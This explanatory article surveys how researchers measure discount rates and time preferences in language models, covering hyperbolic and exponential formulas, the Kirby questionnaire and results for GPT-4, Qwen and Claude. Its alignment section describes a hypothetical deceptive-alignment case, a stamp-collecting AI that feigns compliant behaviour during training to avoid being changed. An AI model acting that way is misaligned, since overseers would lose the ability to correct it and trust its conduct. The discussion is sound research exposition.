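# Stated and revealed time preferences of language models

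## What time preference means for a person and for a language model

Time preference is how much the value an agent places on an outcome depends on when the outcome occurs. Psychologists and economists measure it in people by asking them to choose between, for example, 80 dollars today and 85 dollars in 157 days. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025), which compares the USA and Japan, gives this as a typical item from a 27-choice test that Kirby and colleagues published in 1999. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave the same test to language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

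A person who takes the 80 dollars gives up 5 dollars to skip a wait of about five months. A language model neither receives the money nor lives through the wait, so its answer needs more interpretation. Researchers have several reasons to ask anyway. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) aims to audit assistants for a hidden bias toward the present, which could nudge users into short-sighted decisions. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) treats models as economic agents and tries to estimate the numbers that describe how they weigh trade-offs. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, worry that a model that gives weight to distant outcomes could have a reason to hide its aims now.

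A model can have a discount rate without wanting money. Cook and colleagues write that language models "don't actually want anything". Developers first train a model to predict human-written text. Everything after that is called post-training, which includes training the model to follow instructions, adjusting it toward answers that human raters prefer, and using reinforcement learning (training by reward) on reasoning problems. Cook and colleagues argue that learning from human text and feedback leaves tendencies that resemble preferences. A model's discount rate therefore summarizes how its choices vary with delay, and it may or may not correspond to anything stable inside the model.

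### Two formulas for the value of a delayed reward

Economists call a decision between options whose benefits arrive at different times an intertemporal choice. The Scottish economist John Rae began the study of these choices in 1834, when he traced differences in national saving to motives including self-restraint, the wish to leave a bequest, the uncertainty of life and the pull of immediate pleasure. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) recounts how Paul Samuelson combined all such motives into a single number, the discount rate, in a 1937 article. Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way. Economists adopted the model almost at once, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest.

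Samuelson's model discounts exponentially:

V = A·exp(−rD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, V is what the reward is worth now and r is the discount rate. Every extra day removes the same share of whatever value remains. Psychologists mostly use a hyperbolic formula instead, which *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* credits to the psychologist Mazur:

V = A/(1 + kD)

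A higher k means less patience, because value falls faster with delay. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use a k of about 0.013 per day as their human benchmark. At that rate, 1 + kD for a 30-day delay is 1.39, so 100 dollars in 30 days is worth 100/1.39, or about 72 dollars now. Someone with this k would take 75 dollars today instead of waiting, but would turn down 70. The patient end of the range the same researchers found in models is k = 0.0016, roughly an eighth of the human figure. At that rate, the divisor is 1.048 and the same 100 dollars is worth about 95 dollars now.

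The formulas differ in what happens as a reward comes closer. Under the hyperbolic formula, the rate of loss shrinks with delay. At k = 0.013, value falls by 1.3% a day at the start but by only about 0.2% a day after a year. This allows a chooser to reverse a decision without learning anything new. Suppose a very impatient chooser has a k of 0.2. Offered 100 dollars in 30 days or 110 in 31, this chooser prefers the 110, because the two are worth 14.3 and 15.3 dollars now. Thirty days later, the choice is between 100 dollars today and 110 tomorrow, and the chooser takes the 100 because tomorrow's 110 is worth only 92.

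An exponential chooser never reverses a preference this way, because an extra month's delay reduces the value of both options by the same proportion. Cheung (2024) stresses in *Time Preference* that exponential discounting can therefore describe people who are patient or impatient in general, but not someone who plans to wait and then gives in. Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the hyperbolic curve fits language models at all.

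### From a rate to a horizon

It is hard to tell from a rate such as 0.013 how far ahead a chooser looks. One can convert the rate into a time horizon by choosing a threshold below which an outcome hardly counts, then solving for the delay at which the value falls to that threshold. If the threshold is 5% of the original value, the hyperbolic formula gives 1 + kD = 20, so D = 19/k.

| | k = 0.013 per day | k = 0.0016 per day |
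|---|---|---|
| Value now of 100 dollars in 30 days | 72 dollars | 95 dollars |
| Delay at which half the value is left | 77 days | 625 days |
| Delay at which 5% is left, hyperbolic | about 4 years | about 32 years |
| Delay at which 5% is left, exponential with the same 30-day value | about 9 months | about 5 years |

The horizon depends heavily on the threshold. At k = 0.013, it is under 2 years with a 10% threshold and about 21 years with a 1% threshold. It also depends on the formula, as the bottom row shows. A researcher who asked only about 30-day delays could not tell the two curves apart, yet for the human benchmark the 5% horizon is nine months on one curve and four years on the other. A horizon of decades calculated from questions about a few months therefore depends mostly on the formula.

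When decisions come in rounds, researchers usually use a discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps when it is delayed by one period. Cook and colleagues write it as β, *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) uses δ, and reinforcement learning textbooks use γ. When β is near one, the discount rate per period is roughly 1 − β. A reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by β once for every step of delay, and a β close to zero makes the agent short-sighted, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

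The weights 1 + β + β² and so on add up to 1/(1 − β), which practitioners use as an effective horizon. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) gives the usual example, in which an agent with β = 0.99 takes about 100 future steps into account. This is a loose rule, since about 37% of the total weight still falls after step 100. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the span that holds all but a chosen share of the total weight. If that share is 5%, the horizon at β = 0.99 grows from 100 steps to 299. The stricter definition cannot be applied to the hyperbolic formula, because its weights add up without limit over an endless future, so a horizon calculated from k has to use a value threshold.

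A discount factor also means little without the length of its period. A β of 0.99 per day gives an effective horizon of a little over three months, while the same β per month gives more than eight years. A measured β can also reflect more than patience. In one task used by Cook and colleagues, each round has a chance of being the last, so the observed factor is β times the probability that the task continues. With β = 0.99 and a 5% chance of ending, the observed factor is about 0.94 and the effective horizon drops from 100 rounds to 17. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome, including uncertainty, and "time preference" only for the preference for having the benefit sooner.

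A deadline is also different from a time preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use "time horizon" for the future moment at which someone judges the results of a decision. A payment due in ten years is useless for a goal with a five-year deadline, no matter how patient the chooser is.

### Three kinds of short-sightedness

Writers on AI call a model myopic, or short-sighted, in at least three senses, and they are easy to mix up.

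A language model can look ahead even though it generates one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and its first stage of training scores it on predicting the next token. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post that GPT-4 largely drafted from a human author's ideas, explains why. To predict the next move in a chess game, it helps to work out how the opponent will respond several moves later. Also, in a transformer, the standard design for language models, later positions in a text use computations from earlier positions, so training shapes the early computations to serve later predictions too. After the words "The Eiffel Tower", a model begins to retrieve facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is probably "is".

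The post also describes an informal experiment comparing four ordinary transformers with four in which the experimenters blocked this influence of later predictions on earlier computations. The blocked models predicted worse, and the gap widened with model size. The post gives no figures and calls the runs preliminary, so they add little to the argument from the architecture. In any case, this kind of looking ahead concerns only how a model computes its predictions. The training text already exists, so this first stage gives a model no reward for steering events toward a later result.

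A second sense concerns the training episode, one run of a task from start to end. *Non-myopia stories*, a 2023 post, calls a model myopic if it cares only about what happens in the current episode. Its example is a stamp-collecting AI that is rewarded at the end of each day for that day's stamps. The reward doesn't depend on what happens tomorrow, so one might expect the AI to give tomorrow no weight.

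That expectation can fail. Suppose the developers run 100 collectors in parallel and every 50 days overwrite the worst 50 with copies of the best 50. This selects for collectors that do well across many days, even though each day's reward is still separate. The post cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which an outer loop of this kind sometimes produced behaviour that served later episodes. It also argues, without experimental evidence, that training may favour "collect stamps indefinitely" over "collect stamps until 11:59 pm today", because the goal without an end time is simpler.

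Discounting is the remaining sense, and the only one that k or β describes. It reduces the weight of later rewards gradually, whereas the end of an episode cuts that weight to zero at once. One stamp collector might value an evening stamp as much as a morning stamp but give no weight to anything after midnight. Another might give some weight to every future day, but half as much to each day as to the day before. No finite k can represent the first collector, because the hyperbolic formula never reaches zero.

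### Why alignment researchers care about horizons

Alignment researchers care most about whether a model gives weight to outcomes beyond the current episode. Suppose the stamp collector has come to value only blue stamps, while its developers reward stamps of every colour. If it pursues blue stamps openly, it earns less reward, and training will change it. If it values blue stamps indefinitely, it has a reason to avoid that change by collecting all colours during training and pursuing blue stamps later. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. A collector that gives no weight to anything after the current episode has no reason to do it.

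Steep discounting weakens the motive to pretend but doesn't remove it. Suppose the collector gives up 10 blue stamps today by behaving well and gets 1,000 blue stamps in 300 days. At β = 0.99 per day, the later stamps are worth about 49 today, so pretending is worthwhile. At β = 0.9, they are worth practically nothing. A large enough prize could still make pretending worthwhile at any β above zero, so a model that gives later outcomes no weight at all is a special case.

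*Non-myopia stories*, following the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, adds that training itself might push a model toward longer horizons, because the deceptive collector earns more reward in training than the openly blue-loving one. One reader of the post objected that training might instead produce a system that repeats whatever behaviour earned stamps in the past, without having any goal about stamps. Another replied that selection would favour a system able to plan ahead, because it would outperform one that only repeats past behaviour. Knowing a model's discount rate would not resolve this disagreement, which is about what kind of system training produces.

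A short horizon doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Rios-Sialer and colleagues point out that cooperation and trust require an agent to give something up now for later benefits, and that an agent with authority over high-stakes decisions has to weigh long-term effects. For example, an agent that ignored the next decade would give bad advice on pensions or infrastructure.

### What a choice about money can show

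The choice between 80 dollars today and 85 dollars in 157 days shows only how a model discounts later rewards. The delay is only described in the prompt, and the model finishes its answer in seconds. A model that gave no weight to anything beyond the current episode could still pick the 85 dollars, because human writing on personal finance recommends patience or because raters liked prudent answers. A model with long-term goals could just as well pick the 80 dollars. The discount rate k, whether low or high, is therefore poor evidence of whether a model has long-term goals.

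Even in people, such choices measure time preference imperfectly. Cohen and colleagues object that people rarely spend a payment on the day it arrives, so they usually enjoy what it buys at a different time. Cheung adds that a person may take the sooner sum because they doubt the later one will come. Language models present a further difficulty, which is that a model may recognise a textbook problem and reproduce the standard solution, more like an economics student than like someone with a stake in the outcome. Cook and colleagues noticed this in the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

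The kind of choice a researcher observes therefore matters. A stated preference is what a model reports about its priorities, or what it says it would choose when its answer has no consequences. A revealed preference is one researchers infer from choices whose consequences the model faces within the task. For example, a model that turns down a job offer in a simulated search receives only unemployment benefit for another round. The answer to the 80-dollar question is a stated preference by this definition. Usage varies, and Mazyaki and colleagues call the preferences they infer from answers to time-tradeoff questions "revealed".

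Whether rewards are real or hypothetical has mattered less for people than economists feared, at least in choices about money. Cheung cites a meta-analysis in which hypothetical rewards made no difference to estimates of impatience. People's descriptions of themselves are a weaker guide to their choices. In one German study, how patient or impatient people said they generally were had a correlation of only 0.15 with their choices for real money. Researchers cannot run the same check on a language model by paying it after a delay, so the nearest substitute is a task in which its choices affect what happens next.

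## How a set of choices becomes a discount rate

All procedures for measuring a discount rate look for the point at which waiting stops being worth it, but they differ in how they find it and how they handle answers that don't fit.

### The 27-item questionnaire

The Kirby questionnaire asks 27 questions such as "55 dollars today or 75 dollars in 61 days?" The subject sees only the amounts and the delay, and the researcher records which option it picks. Each item has an indifference rate, the k at which both options are worth the same. Solving the hyperbolic formula for k gives:

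k = (later amount/sooner amount − 1)/delay

A person values 55 dollars today and 75 dollars in 61 days equally if their discount rate, k, is (75/55 − 1)/61, or about 0.006 per day. Someone with a higher k takes the 55 dollars, and someone with a lower k waits. For 25 dollars today or 60 dollars in 14 days, the break-even k is (60/25 − 1)/14, or 0.1 per day, so only a very impatient person turns down the 60 dollars.

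The items cover nine values of k from 0.00016 to 0.25, each about two and a half times the one before. Each value has three items, one each with a small, medium and large later reward. A consistent subject takes the immediate money on every item whose k is below the subject's own and waits on every item whose k is above it. PhenX Toolkit's *Protocol*, the questionnaire's entry in a catalogue of biomedical research measures, estimates the subject's k as the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the two values between which the subject switches from taking the money to waiting. Suppose someone takes the 55 dollars in the first example but prefers 80 dollars in 30 days to 54 today, an item with a k of 0.016. This person's k lies between 0.006 and 0.016, and the estimate is 0.0098.

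A person whose true k equals the human benchmark of 0.013 would also score 0.0098. Any k between 0.001 and 0.0025 scores 0.0016, the patient end of the range that Rios-Sialer and colleagues found in models. A single score therefore determines k only to within a factor of about 2.5.

Many subjects switch back and forth between immediate and delayed rewards. *Discounting of delayed rewards* (Yeh, Tegge and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to score their answers. For each candidate k, the scorer counts the immediate choices on items with a k below it and the delayed choices on items with a k at or above it, then picks the candidate with the highest count. The consistency score is the share of answers that agree with the chosen k.

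*Scoring the 27-Item Monetary Choice Questionnaire*, beezdiscounting's guide to a scoring program, works through one respondent's answers. The respondent takes the immediate money on all 18 items with a k of 0.016 or less and waits on all six items with a k of 0.1 or more. On the three items with a k of 0.041, the respondent takes the immediate money twice and once waits 19 days for 25 dollars instead of taking 14 today. The program estimates an overall k of 0.065, which is consistent with 26 of the 27 answers (96%). Scoring the small, medium and large rewards separately gives k values of 0.026, 0.064 and 0.065. Their geometric mean is 0.047, so the same answers produce two different overall rates.

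The program also returns a discount rate when the answers hardly follow a pattern. In the guide's simulated sample of 80 respondents, consistency averages 63%, yet the mean k is 0.06, which looks plausible. *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting*, a study of people, treats any set of answers less than 80% consistent as unusable.

High consistency doesn't guarantee a meaningful rate either. A subject that always picks the delayed option gets a k of 0.00016, and one that always picks the immediate option gets 0.25, both with perfect consistency. According to the PhenX Toolkit, the questionnaire therefore cannot distinguish between very impulsive people. The extended version in *Temporal distortion may mediate the association between problematic mobile gaming and delay discounting* adds nine items with k values up to 4.0. At the patient end, a subject with a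 k of 0.0001 and one that ignores delay altogether also give identical answers.

### Price lists and direct questions

A price list orders the choices so that the row where a subject switches from the later payment to the earlier one determines its discount rate. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a list where each row offers a choice between 6 dollars in six weeks and a payment in five weeks that rises from 3 to 7 dollars down the list. If a subject first prefers the earlier payment at 5.75 dollars, the dataset's formula gives a yearly rate of (6/5.75)^52 − 1, or about 810%.

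If the subject had switched one row earlier, at 5.50 dollars, the rate would have been about 9,100%. The rows are only 25 cents apart, but the formula compounds one week's difference 52 times. With short delays and small sums, the yearly rate is therefore very sensitive to the gap between rows. If the researcher asks only for the switching row, the subject also has no chance to contradict itself, so the answer can't show whether its choices are consistent.

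Researchers can skip the list and ask for the indifference point directly, a method economists call matching. *Artificial Finance* (2025) asked models what payment in one year, and what payment in ten, would be as attractive as 100 dollars now. An answer of 110 dollars for one year implies a rate of 10%. At the same rate, the ten-year answer would be about 259 dollars.

Another method adjusts each offer based on the previous answer, raising the later amount when the subject refuses to wait and lowering it when the subject agrees to. According to Cheung, economists who pay their participants are wary of both methods because rewarding honest answers to a matching question takes a complicated mechanism, and people whose offers are adjusted might misstate their early preferences to get better offers later. These objections are much weaker for a model that receives no payment.

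Whether the offers rise or fall can matter too. In *An exploration of relationships between associative and non-associative measures of inhibition*, people made the choices for each delay twice, once with the immediate amount rising from 5 pounds and once with it falling from 1,000. The researchers averaged the two switching points before fitting the hyperbolic curve.

### Fitting a curve to repeated choices

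A language model can answer the same question many times, so researchers can measure how often it waits instead of recording a single answer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered models 1,000 dollars now or another amount after a delay of 1 to 60 months. The delayed amount ranged from 500 to 30,000 dollars. For each delay, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve of this general form:

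P(wait) = 1/(1 + exp(−s(M − M*)))

M is the delayed amount, and s sets how sharply the choice changes with M. The indifference point, M*, is the delayed amount at which the model chooses to wait half the time. Suppose the immediate payment is 1,000 dollars and M* is 1,250 dollars at a delay of one year. A payment a year away then keeps 1,000/1,250, or 80%, of its value. Repeating this calculation at each delay gives a discount curve.

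The researchers then fit the exponential and hyperbolic formulas to that curve and compare their average errors. If 80% of the value is left after one year, the exponential formula predicts that 33% is left after five years, or an indifference point of about 3,050 dollars. The hyperbolic formula predicts 44%, or 2,250 dollars, so it fits better if the model is indifferent at about 2,250 dollars. *Impulsivity and Cigarette Smoking* (Bickel, Odum and Madden, 1999) reports that the hyperbolic formula fitted people's choices better in 74 of 89 comparisons.

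Comparing fits shows only which of the two candidate curves matches the choices better, and both curves assume that the subject discounts in an orderly way. Mazeika and colleagues excluded models without consistent discount curves from their main analysis, which limits what their comparison covers. This limit matters because *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) fitted the chance of waiting against both delay and premium and did not find the expected steady pattern in most models. *EconEvals* (2025) addresses the problem by reporting a reliability score with each model's best-fitting interest rate.

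### Separating noise from preference

A subject that answers erratically can look more patient than it is. Random-utility estimation deals with this by treating each choice as a comparison of two values plus random error, and by estimating the size of the error together with the discount rate. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, used it to estimate discount rates for OpenAI's GPT-4. They offered GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 a choice between 1,000 units of a survey currency in one month and a larger amount up to three years after that. Their formula for the value of an amount A after D months is exponential, with a yearly discount rate R:

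V = A/(1 + R)^(D/12)

The chance of waiting depends on both values and on a noise parameter μ:

P(wait) = V_later^(1/μ)/(V_sooner^(1/μ) + V_later^(1/μ))

When μ is close to zero, the subject almost always picks the option with the higher value. When μ is very large, the subject picks each option about half the time. The table compares two subjects that both discount at 100% a year but differ in noise. The sooner option is always 1,000 units.

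| Amount offered one year after the sooner option | Chance of waiting, μ = 0.1 | Chance of waiting, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 1% | 38% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 43% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 60% |

The full pattern of answers shows that both subjects are indifferent at 2,000. A researcher who offered only the two smallest amounts and counted the patient answers would wrongly conclude that the noisy subject was far more patient. Researchers estimate R and μ by finding the pair of values that makes the observed answers most probable.

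This method fails if the subject doesn't trade time against money. A lexicographic chooser compares the dates first and considers the amounts only if the dates are the same. Goli and Singh concluded that GPT-3.5 chose this way, apart from random variation. It chose the later payment about 22% of the time, and this share hardly changed as the interest on offer rose from 5% to 200% a year. The model could compare amounts, since it picked the larger of two payments on the same date 74% of the time, and did so more often when the amounts differed more.

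No finite discount rate fits this pattern. A very large μ would make the amounts irrelevant but push the share of patient answers toward 50%, so R would also have to grow without limit to keep the share at 22%. Goli and Singh therefore did not estimate a rate for GPT-3.5.

Other procedures can hide the problem. A chooser that always takes the earlier date gets a k of 0.25 and a perfect consistency score on the Kirby questionnaire. On the price list in *Twin-2K-500*, the same chooser never switches, so the dataset records a missing value.

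### When the subject is a language model

Asking a model the same question 100 times is like asking one person 100 times and wiping their memory in between. It measures how much one subject's answers vary, not how much answers vary across a population. To keep the answers independent, Goli and Singh started a new conversation for every question. They also added a scripted line in which the model agreed to take part, because it sometimes replied that an AI has no preferences. *Artificial Finance* instead asked its 14 questions in one session, where earlier answers can influence later ones.

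Some of the noise is the researcher's own choice. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a setting called temperature controls how strictly it follows the scores. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, who study choices about risk, show that this process is mathematically identical to a random-utility model when the answer is a single token. The odds between options A and B are

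P(A)/P(B) = exp((u_A − u_B)/τ)

where u is the score and τ the temperature. If A's score is higher by 1, the model picks A over B 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. If the scores are equal, it picks each half the time at any temperature. Doubling the temperature therefore doubles the estimated μ but leaves the indifference point where it was. That guarantee ends when the model writes out its reasoning first, because temperature then also affects the reasoning.

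For models with public weights, researchers can calculate the exact probability from the scores in one run. For closed models, they usually have to estimate this probability from repeated answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked most questions ten times at a temperature of 1. If the true chance of waiting is 50%, ten answers give an estimate with a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

The order of the options also matters, because some models favour whichever comes first. Mazeika and colleagues ask each question in both orders and average the results. They argue that a model that always answers "A" is expressing indifference. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between 3,000 dollars and a car, but it consistently took the money at 10,000 dollars and the car at 1,000. This supports their interpretation for that choice. If the model had answered "A" at every amount, the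 average would have been 50% throughout, and there would be no indifference point to find.

Models may also have seen the test in training, since the PhenX Toolkit publishes all 27 Kirby items with their k values. Mazyaki and colleagues gave a model a price list that offered 20 cents in four weeks or a shrinking sum now, then asked how it had chosen. The model replied that it had recognised a classic experiment and calculated a plausible switching point for a human. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but the process described here would produce a tidy, human-looking rate without any underlying preference. An easy partial safeguard is to change an item's amounts and delay while keeping its k the same. For instance, 55 dollars today or 75 in 61 days can be replaced with 50 dollars today or 70 in 67 days.

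*Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* (1999), which introduced the questionnaire, gave each participant a one-in-six chance of receiving a reward they had chosen. Models have no chance of receiving what they choose, but without payments researchers can ask about any delay. Cheung notes that real payments limit economists to delays of about a year.

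### Why rates from different instruments don't compare directly

Psychologists usually report k per day, and economists usually report a compound rate per year. No single conversion exists, because the yearly rate that matches a given k depends on the delay:

| Delay | Yearly rate at k = 0.013 per day | Yearly rate at k = 0.0016 per day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | about 5,400% | about 77% |
| 1 year | about 475% | about 58% |
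| 10 years | about 47% | about 21% |

The Kirby items use delays of 7 to 186 days, while Mazeika and colleagues used delays of up to five years. If the researcher reported a yearly discount rate, a subject that follows the hyperbolic formula perfectly would look much more patient on the longer delays.

The choice of human benchmark can reverse a conclusion. Goli and Singh estimated yearly rates of roughly 170% to 220% for GPT-4 when it answered without explaining itself. They called it impatient because the human studies they cite found rates below 100%. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a human benchmark of k = 0.013, which corresponds to about 475% over a year, and GPT-4 would look patient by that standard. Giving people and models the same items and scoring them the same way is safer.

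Discount rates also often differ with the size of the reward, according to beezdiscounting. Kirby's later rewards go up to 85 dollars, while Mazeika and colleagues start from 1,000.

All the calculations above also assume that twice the money is worth twice as much. If a subject is indifferent between 1,000 dollars now and 1,210 in a year, that assumption gives a discount rate of 21%. If satisfaction instead grows with the square root of the amount, the later payment brings only 10% more satisfaction, and the discount rate is 10%. Economists disagree about how much to correct for this. Cheung reports that the correction lowers discount rates substantially when the relationship between money and satisfaction is estimated from choices about risk, but barely changes them when it is estimated from choices over time.

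## How patient models look in one-off choices about money

In 2023 and 2024, researchers offered language models a choice between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, and mostly found them less patient than people. In 2026, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found several models far more patient than people. The models had changed by then, but so had the questions, the delays and the human comparison groups.

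### Early models mostly took the sooner payment

Goli and Singh tested the March and June 2023 releases of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models chose between a sooner payment and a larger one 1 to 36 months later. The larger payment included interest of 5% to 200% a year, so 1,000 tokens, the survey's currency, grew to between 1,050 and 3,000 after a year's wait. Nine delays and seven interest rates gave 63 choices, each posed in 22 languages. GPT-3.5 answered each version of the question 100 times. GPT-4, which cost about 30 times as much to query, answered each version ten times.

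GPT-3.5 took the later payment 22% of the time regardless of the interest rate, and no discount rate can describe this lexicographic pattern. GPT-4 took it only 16% of the time, but it did respond to interest. Its estimated discount rate was roughly 170% to 220% a year. The best offer paid 200%, so a chooser with such a rate would turn down nearly every later payment. Offers of 300% or 400% would have allowed a more precise estimate.

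Both payments were at least a month away, so a special preference for immediate money could not have caused GPT-4's impatience. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) did include immediate payments, following the design of a 1991 experiment on people by Rachlin and colleagues. A typical item offered 1,000 dollars in one month or 920 dollars now. The delay ranged from one month to 50 years and the immediate sum from 0 to 1,000 dollars, for a total of 217 choices. Each model answered each choice 100 times. For every delay, the researchers looked for the immediate sum at which the model switched between the immediate and delayed payments.

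Of the nine models, only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed a competence check. To pass, a model had to value 1,000 dollars less as the delay grew, and it had to prefer some money later to no money now. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two sizes of Llama 2 failed the second requirement because they sometimes chose 0 dollars now. A model that compares dates before amounts would make the same choice, so the failures support Goli and Singh's conclusion about GPT-3.5.

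All three remaining models discounted more steeply than the people in the 1991 experiment. The hyperbolic formula accounted for 99% of the variation in GPT-4's switching points and 97% for GPT-4 Turbo, but only 57% for Gemini, so k summarizes Gemini's choices poorly. The competence check excluded four models that would have looked even more impatient.

The GPT-4 finding is the most secure because both teools used the same June 2023 version and reached the same conclusion with different procedures. Ross and colleagues could not rule out that the models were repeating answers to similar tests in their training data. But copying human answers should have brought the models closer to the human rate, so copying doesn't easily explain the difference. Newer models have replaced all of these, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

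### Languages and currencies

English speakers usually have to mark the future with a word such as "will", while German speakers can use the present tense and say, literally, "I go to the cinema tomorrow". Earlier research on people linked weak future marking, as in German and Mandarin, to more saving and planning. Goli and Singh tested whether GPT-4 shows the same pattern across 22 languages, ten of which mark the future weakly. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the yearly discount rate in each group of languages.

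| | Weak future marking | Strong future marking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 only gives its choice | 172% to 195% | 195% to 221% |
| GPT-4 explains first, then chooses | 121% to 137% | 130% to 147% |

GPT-4 was somewhat more patient in the languages with weak future marking, as one would expect from research on people, but the difference is small and the intervals in the bottom row overlap. Individual languages differed far more, with GPT-4 choosing the later payment 29% of the time in Malay and 5% in Russian. The ranking of the languages also changed considerably with the model and the prompt. With only 22 languages, it is hard to separate grammar from other differences, such as how much of the model's training text was in each language. There is much better evidence that the language of the question matters than that grammar is the reason.

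The currency may matter too. When Goli and Singh replaced tokens with US dollars in English, they estimated a discount rate of 119% a year. With Danish kroner in Danish, it was 129%. Both are below the pooled rates for tokens but far above the human rates they cite, which are 4% to 30% in dollar studies and 25% to 28% in kroner studies.

### The same model with a budget to divide

GPT-3.5 looked quite different when it could split its money. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 points to divide between a reward today and a reward in one month. Each point bought a certain amount of either reward, and the exchange rates changed at random over 25 rounds. The researchers ran the 25 rounds 100 times and gave the same kind of task to a sample of Americans. They then fitted this formula to the answers:

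U = α·u(today) + (1 − α)·u(in one month)

Here u is the satisfaction from each reward, and α is the weight on today. An α of 0.5 means timing makes no difference. The estimated α was 0.504 for GPT-3.5 and 0.513 for people. Dividing 1 − α by α gives the monthly discount factor, which is 0.984 for the model and 0.949 for people. Compounded over a year, these correspond to discount rates of about 21% and 87%. By this measure, GPT-3.5 was more patient than people, even though Goli and Singh found that it hardly responded to interest.

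The other tasks in the experiment cast doubt on this patience. The model also divided points between two risky assets, between itself and another person, and between meat and tomatoes.

| Task | Weight in the formula | Model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today or next month | on today | 0.504 | 0.513 |
| Two risky assets | on the better outcome | 0.508 | 0.618 |
| Self or another person | on self | 0.512 | 0.735 |
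| Meat or tomatoes | on meat | 0.501 | 0.583 |

The model gave almost equal weight to any two goods. Its preference for balanced splits, which the researchers estimated separately, was also nearly the same in all four tasks, while people's varied widely. It still bought more of whichever good was cheaper, more reliably than people did. The simplest explanation is that it applied the same rule about prices and balance to all goods. If so, an α of 0.504 is weak evidence of patience, because it shows that the model treated today and next month much like meat and tomatoes.

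When Chen and colleagues offered the model a menu of 11 fixed splits instead of letting it choose any split, its choices became much less consistent, so the researchers did not estimate its preferences in that format. A choice between two payments is a shorter menu of the same kind.

### Does a hyperbolic curve mean that models value the future?

Mazeika and colleagues studied the shape of the discount curve using language models' choices between 1,000 dollars now and a sum delayed by up to five years. The hyperbolic formula closely matched the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the exponential formula matched them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit worsened as scores rose on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

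The researchers call this "highly significant" because the hyperbolic form "places greater weight on long-term outcomes", and they conclude that larger models give considerable weight to future value. The reasoning holds when a hyperbolic and an exponential chooser discount equally over short delays. If both value 100 dollars in 30 days at 72 dollars now, a reward five years away keeps 4% of its value for the hyperbolic chooser and practically none for the exponential one.

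But two choosers can have different short-term discount rates. An exponential chooser who discounts at 5% a year values a reward five years away at 78% of its immediate value. A hyperbolic chooser with the human benchmark of k = 0.013 per day values it at 4%, and gives more weight to delayed rewards than the exponential chooser only when the delay exceeds about 130 years. A model can also fit the hyperbolic formula perfectly with any k. After five years, a reward retains about 26% of its value with a k of 0.0016 and about 0.3% with a k of 0.16. We therefore can't infer from the improving fit how much weight larger models give to the future.

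People discount hyperbolically too, and psychologists use the same curve to describe impulsive behaviour. In the 1999 study that introduced the Kirby questionnaire, it described the choices of people addicted to heroin, who had a k of 0.025, so a hyperbolic curve doesn't by itself show concern for the distant future.

Larger models may also fit the curve better because they have learned more about human behaviour. When the model that Mazyaki and colleagues questioned explained its calculation of a human-looking switching point, it cited the economist David Laibson and research showing that people discount hyperbolically. A model that has learned more of this research could produce a more hyperbolic curve without giving any more weight to the future.

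The preference reversals that hyperbolic discounting predicts would be a more direct test of the discount curve's shape. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes the classic item for this, a choice between 100 dollars in 30 days and 110 dollars in 31 days. With these amounts, only a chooser with a k above 0.1 per day would wait for the 110 dollars here but take the 100 dollars if the choice were between today and tomorrow. Even someone at the human benchmark would take the 110 dollars both times, as a patient exponential chooser would. A chooser with a k of 0.0016 would reverse only if the later sum were between 15 and 16 cents larger. Testing patient models this way requires much smaller premiums or longer gaps between the payments.

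### The patient scores of 2026

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the 27-item Kirby questionnaire to two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and to commercial Gemini and Claude models. The models answered without writing out any reasoning. The two Qwen models also answered in the role of a heroin user, because the original study compared people addicted to heroin with a control group.

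| Respondent | k per day | Answers consistent with that k |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Claude | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B as a heroin user | 0.0041 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin user | 0.0025 | 89% |
| People, control group | 0.013 | 96% |
| People addicted to heroin | 0.025 | 94% |

Without the role, the models' discount rates were between a fifth and an eighth of the control group's. The models were patient only compared with the people in the 1999 study, and they did not always wait. For example, a chooser with a k of 0.0016 takes 80 dollars today over 85 dollars in 157 days, although waiting would pay the equivalent of about 15% a year.

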